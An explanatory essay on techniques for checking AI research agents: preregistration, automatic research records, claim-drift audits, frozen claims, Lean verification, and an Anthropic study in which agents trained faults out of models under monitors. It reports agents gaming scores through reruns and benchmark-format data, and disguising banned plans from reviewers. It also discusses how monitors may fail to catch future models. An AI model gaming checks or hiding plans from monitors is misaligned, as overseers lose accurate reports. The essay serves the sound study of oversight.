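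The closest experiment tests *CONFIRM*, a system for brain-imaging research (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). An agent writes a plan in a fixed schema, and the system locks it before anything reads the outcome data. Ordinary code then runs the analysis and applies five checks, including whether the result survives correction for every test tried and replicates in a second group of people. The strictest version of CONFIRM accepted none of 150 deliberately flawed claims, while four other methods accepted 23–38%. But the other methods judged the same locked claims, so the comparison measures the effect of the checks, not of planning. The researchers also designed the flaws to break the rules the checks enforce.

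CONFIRM's strictest version also rejected 59% of the claims that published research supports. Most of these rejections look reasonable, since 87% of the rejected claims failed to replicate in the second group. After a rejection, the agent can propose revised analyses, and the required standard of evidence rises with each new hypothesis it tests, but it can't change the original question or the predicted direction of the effect. If the plan predicted that a brain region would be smaller in patients and it turned out to be larger, the agent couldn't follow up the surprise under this procedure. Someone would have to write a new plan and find data that the agent hadn't used.

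*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tests preregistration on a narrower problem, in which researchers adjust how a language model labels their data until they get the result they want. Under the paper's rule, researchers must fix their procedure using current models, then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. Four of the six later models could still produce the wrong result under at least one setup, but the rule reduced manipulation because researchers couldn't search for that setup in advance. The paper suggests the same rule for AI scientists but tests it only on labelling tasks.

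Agents could also exploit preregistration, because they can write a plan with almost no effort. An agent that registers 20 plans and reports only the one that succeeds has the same 64% chance of a false positive as one that runs 20 tests with no plan. A registry for agents would therefore have to show every plan an agent or its user has filed, including those that never led to a report. The scaffold would also have to keep the data locked until the agent files its plan, or the agent could run the analysis first and then register the result as a prediction.

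## How can free exploration be combined with a checkable record?

Preregistration works best when a team can state its question before the research starts. For open-ended work, the team can let the agent search freely and instead fix the record of the search, the tests a result must pass, what the report may claim, or the wording of a claim before anyone checks it. Researchers published designs of all four kinds in 2026, and none of them prescribes what the agent tries next.

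### A record that the researcher doesn't have to write

The ARA package has places for dead ends and changes of direction, but somebody has to record them. Earlier attempts to preserve this kind of knowledge, such as journals for negative results, gave researchers extra work with little reward. Liu and colleagues try to avoid this with the Live Research Manager, a set of written instructions that any coding agent can load. When a researcher works with a coding agent, their conversation already contains the researcher's requests, the results and the abandoned ideas as text, so an agent using the manager only has to sort them.

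It runs only after a working session ends, when it goes through the conversation, tool outputs and code changes to pick out the events that matter. It sorts them into seven types (decision, experiment, dead end, pivot, claim, heuristic and observation) and files each in the right layer of the package.

The manager also tags every event by origin, as "user", "ai-suggested", "ai-executed" or "user-revised". In the invented study, the agent might suggest trying the "I don't know" trick on dates alone. The manager would tag the idea "ai-suggested" and the training run "ai-executed". The idea keeps its tag until the researcher explicitly confirms it, so an AI's suggestion can't become a human decision unnoticed.

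Some events don't fit a type yet. For example, if an agent reads fifty false answers and many concern dates, this could be an important cause or an accident of which answers it read. The manager keeps such an observation in a separate staging folder and promotes it to a claim only after a sign that the matter is settled, such as a linked experiment's result or the researcher's agreement. If a later result overturns a decision, the manager updates the affected claims and settings but keeps the original reasoning in the exploration graph.

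A record of failures could be very valuable. Liu and colleagues analysed 24,008 agent runs on the RE-Bench engineering tasks and found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the total cost. Agents without a record of those failures may repeat them, although the earlier experiments with failure records show that reading such records can also anchor an agent.

The researcher writes nothing, so the main resource used is the tokens the model needs to read each session. A person still has to spend time confirming suggestions. If a group of agents works overnight without a researcher, hundreds of suggestions may be waiting in the morning, and the team will be tempted to let another AI confirm them.

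The manager also doesn't check whether its records are true. A language model selects which events to record, and it could omit a failed run as trivial. Liu and colleagues' comparisons between ARAs and papers used packages compiled from finished research, so they don't measure how much the manager misses during live work. A team could reduce the risk of omissions by keeping the full transcripts and having the scaffold log every run.

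*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* proposes a different record, a "dialog report" that an AI writes from the transcripts after the project ends. The report quotes the human's words exactly and counts the times the human or the AI corrected the other in a way that changed the next technical step, the scope or the conditions for accepting a result. It gives no overall percentage for the AI's share, because one conceptual correction can't sensibly be weighed against thousands of lines of code. The report could show, for example, that an AI ran its experiments before anyone had agreed on their design, which a reader couldn't discover from the results. But it would be less useful than an ARA to someone who needs the settings of a failed run.

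### Free methods and fixed tests

Wen and colleagues' agents did worse with a fixed workflow than with none. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), published by Anthropic in August 2026, describes a larger experiment that again let agents choose their own methods, but with stricter tests. The experiment covered ten known faults of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to train it out of a small model. They could use almost any training method, as long as each attempt took no more than about 30 minutes on one graphics chip.

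Each fault had three to five public benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. This measure is much like Wen and colleagues' "performance gap recovered".

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so an agent couldn't make up for failing one benchmark by doing well on the others. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0, which is zero.

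The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions. A separate program did the scoring and also ran a hidden benchmark to test whether the improvement carried over. The hidden benchmark's data was stored under a user account that the agents couldn't read. The program rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's performance in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

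The agents had to fill in one form, a short paper written before each training run that described the method and gave no results. The system then locked the text. One AI monitor read the code for banned shortcuts, such as copying a stronger model's answers. Another rejected the method if the code differed materially from the paper. This was like preregistering one experiment at a time, since the agent could choose a completely different method for its next attempt.

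On all ten faults, the top-ranked method scored higher than the original model on the hidden benchmark. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising methods. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

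Freedom to choose didn't make the agents especially adventurous. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique.

The limits on lost ability were also looser than they appear. For all ten faults, the reported methods lowered the model's instruction-following score, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and all ten passed. The test had only 200 prompts, so each score had a margin of error of about six points either way. The program rejected a method only if the whole range around its score fell below the range for the original model, which took a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that the model's abilities are unchanged.

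But a good limit can make a big difference. In a separate run on a 32-billion-parameter model, agents worked on ten safety problems at once. The highest-scoring attempt closed 48% of the gap, but the program rejected it because the model had started refusing too many harmless requests. The best attempt that passed every check closed only 22%.

After each run, other Claude models read the full transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. They found suspected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same model in the hope of a better score, as Arcadia Impact's agents did. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts used training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight disguised a banned plan from the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the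 top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of the chips. Most of the human work went into the benchmarks. The team inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each one before accepting it. After that, software and AI monitors did nearly all the checking. They only checked for abilities and faults that somebody had decided to measure, so this design can't help with a fault that nobody has noticed.

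### Checking a report against the work

A report can misdescribe a method that passes every test. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, give the example of an agent that proposes an addition to an existing model but writes code that replaces the model. The score is real, but it is for a different method from the one proposed.

They call an unresolved mismatch of this kind claim drift. It can occur between the published evidence and the idea, between the idea and the code, or between the experiment and the conclusion. An agent may change its design any number of times, as long as it updates the claims to match.

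The research system XCIENTIST is designed to prevent drift by having agents check and repair their work at each stage. It first stores passages from earlier research and the methods and test conditions they describe. When an agent settles on an idea, the system writes a contract that lists the permitted operations, the required comparisons and files, and the checks the work must pass. One agent does the work, and a separate validator inspects it before the next stage can begin. If the evidence is weak or incomplete, the system can repair the work or make a narrower claim. Failed checks and repairs stay in the record, and the system audits the report again after writing it.

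In one study, for example, XCIENTIST developed a memory system for AI agents that raised a measure of answer quality from 0.306 to 0.391 and used 64% fewer tokens. But some of the system's components were not tested by removing them and measuring the difference. The evidence therefore supports a claim about the system as a whole, but not about which components produced the gain.

Wang and colleagues audited claims from XCIENTIST and three other systems on the same three research topics. They checked each claim against the relevant sources, code or experiments and marked it as supported, mismatched or unverifiable. The table adds up their counts, and the last column leaves out the unverifiable claims.

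| System | Checks | Mismatches | Unverifiable | Mismatches among verifiable cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 (7%) | 0.9% |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 (50%) | 1.8% |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 (59%) | 13.0% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 (42%) | 9.9% |

XCIENTIST's main advantage is that its records let an auditor reach a verdict. Its claims went through about three times as many checks as each other system's, yet far fewer of its checks were unverifiable. Confirmed mismatches were rare for every system, but the other three may have had more than were confirmed, because an auditor can't confirm a mismatch if the relevant record is missing.

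The audit probably favours XCIENTIST somewhat, since Wang and colleagues built the system to keep the kinds of record the audit checks for. Each system also made its own claims, and some may have been easier to verify than others. The comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the validators or repairs helped.

This design takes more computation because a second agent has to inspect each stage. It also requires somebody to specify what counts as passing. AI validators do most of the checking. They can establish that a report matches the experiment, but the experiment may still be a poor one. In the invented study, the grader could count vague wrong answers as declined, and a report that described this correctly would pass an audit for claim drift.

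### Freezing the claim before checking it

An agent can also check the wrong claim. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* distinguishes the author's claim, the artefact that a computer runs to check it (such as a statistical script or a formal theorem), and the verdict. A reliable tool guarantees that the verdict is right for the artefact, but not that the artefact represents the claim. For example, if a claim covers all topics but the agent's script tests only dates, the script can run without error and still not test the claim.

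The framework therefore freezes the exact wording of every claim before any tool runs, so an agent can't replace a difficult claim with an easier one. Unlike preregistration, this can happen after the exploration, and the claim can come from anywhere. The AI then writes a version of each claim for each tool directly from the frozen wording. If it translated one tool's code into another's, a single misreading would affect both, and their agreement would be misleading.

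Next, the AI translates each artefact literally back into an ordinary sentence. The sentence might show, for example, that the code tried only one pair of numbers when the claim was about all numbers. A person can notice this without reading code. An auditor can also change one number or assumption in the artefact and run it again. If the check still passes when the change should have made it fail, it wasn't using that number or assumption.

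The paper tests the first part of this process on two short mathematical claims. One is that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x of zero or more, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. Only the claim's author can say which was intended. The system detected the ambiguity and split the claim into two versions before running any tools. Wolfram Language and Lean both refuted the exact version and proved the rounded one, while MATLAB was inconclusive on both.

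People make decisions like this at four fixed points in the framework. They state the claims and the conditions for accepting them, review how the system interpreted anything ambiguous, decide what to do about each mismatch, and accept or reject the final verdicts.

The three tools took 91 seconds in total, but nobody has measured how much human time the whole process needs or how many errors it catches. The team didn't run the later audit on its example. It also used the same AI to write every version of the claims and every back-translation, so the AI could have made the same mistake each time. A back-translation can also be wrong, for instance if the AI describes what the code was supposed to do instead of what it does.

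### What a formal proof settles

The largest test of these ideas so far is in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 AI-generated manuscripts on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day, leaving 719 (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026).

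OpenAI released very little about how the model found these results. Only ten of the proofs come with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. This doesn't matter much to a reader who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, because a proof can be checked without knowing how anyone found it. But a proof doesn't show which approaches failed or how much help the model had.

About 42% of the main results have a complete proof in Lean. Lean checks that the formal statement follows from the axioms, so the reader doesn't have to trust OpenAI, the model or the written argument. This is a much stronger guarantee than any other check described here provides.

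The reader must still decide whether the formal statement expresses the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed this for the collection. A mismatch can be hard to see. For example, Lean gives the greatest lower bound of an empty set of real numbers the value 0, so a formula can appear to describe something that doesn't exist. A statement also still compiles if a translator replaces "odd" with "prime".

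*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* cites two cases of such errors. In a Lean version of a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, one estimate used m + 5 derivatives where the text had m + 4. In another project, AIs translated 26 textbooks into Lean and did most of the checking of meaning themselves. Many of the formal statements were wrong.

A Lean proof may also establish the paper's theorem by a different method. The theorem would then be true, but the paper's written proof could still contain a mistake, which matters to a mathematician who wants to use that proof's method elsewhere.

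Results without Lean code depend on the written proof, and OpenAI warns in its repository that some of them "could have issues". *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, marks the groups of papers that have Lean code, which helps readers decide where to look first. But some groups contain more than one paper (the 40 groups in theoretical computer science contain 73), so a mark doesn't guarantee that every paper in the group has a formal proof.

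A single sign error undermined all three withdrawn papers by invalidating the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It is unclear whether any of the three had Lean code. If any did, the code was probably incomplete, took another route or proved a different statement, because a complete Lean proof that followed the faulty argument should have failed at the wrong sign. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes that included repaired proofs and corrected statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, suspects that people will find more errors.

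Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. Checking that a formal statement matches the problem requires someone who understands both Lean and the field, and few people do. When OpenAI released ten earlier results, its staff helped to write the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* OpenAI accepts responsibility for their correctness. Doing the same for 372 results would be much harder.

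### All four in one open-ended study

Suppose a team gives an agent the open-ended version of the invented study, "Why does this model give false answers?" The agent has a week and a budget, but no workflow. Before it starts, the team puts 2,000 new questions where the agent can't read them. The team also rules out any remedy that reduces correct answers by more than 5% on the questions the remedy is meant to help with.

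In the first session, the agent reads 50 false answers. It notices that 20 are about dates and 9 confuse people with similar names. The record keeper stores both observations as unclassified and tags them as the AI's. The agent follows up on the date errors and tries three versions of the training trick. Two fail, and the record keeper files them as dead ends. The third seems to work.

The agent now freezes its claim: "On questions about dates, the trick reduces the number of wrong answers by at least 25%." It writes a scoring script, and a different model, which hasn't seen the claim, translates the script into prose: "An answer is wrong if it names a single year and that year is incorrect." A researcher compares this description with the claim and sees that the script wouldn't count "probably some time in the 1920s" as wrong when the correct year is 1934. The agent corrects the script before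 anyone opens the hidden questions, 400 of which are about dates.

| Answers to the 400 hidden date questions | Ordinary training | With the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 180 | 172 |
| Wrong, names a single year | 190 | 130 |
| Wrong, but vague | 6 | 38 |
| Declined | 24 | 60 |

The original script would have shown a 32% reduction in wrong answers, from 190 to 130, and confirmed the claim. The corrected script shows a 14% reduction, from 196 to 168, so the claim is false. Correct answers fell by about 4%, which is within the limit. The agent can report the 14% as a new finding, but it would need fresh questions to test any claim based on it.

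The first draft of the report also states that the trick "teaches the model to recognise which dates it doesn't know". An auditing agent searches the record and finds no experiment that tests this. The research agent could run one, but its budget is nearly gone, so it removes the sentence. The record keeps both the objection and the change.

The researchers had to choose the hidden questions, set the limit, compare two sentences and read the auditor's objection, but they didn't have to follow the agent's work all week or read its code. Before accepting the report, someone should still look through the unclassified observations. The agent never returned to the one about people with similar names. Similar names might explain more of the false answers than dates do, but no test or audit would have covered this possibility, because the agent never made a claim about it.
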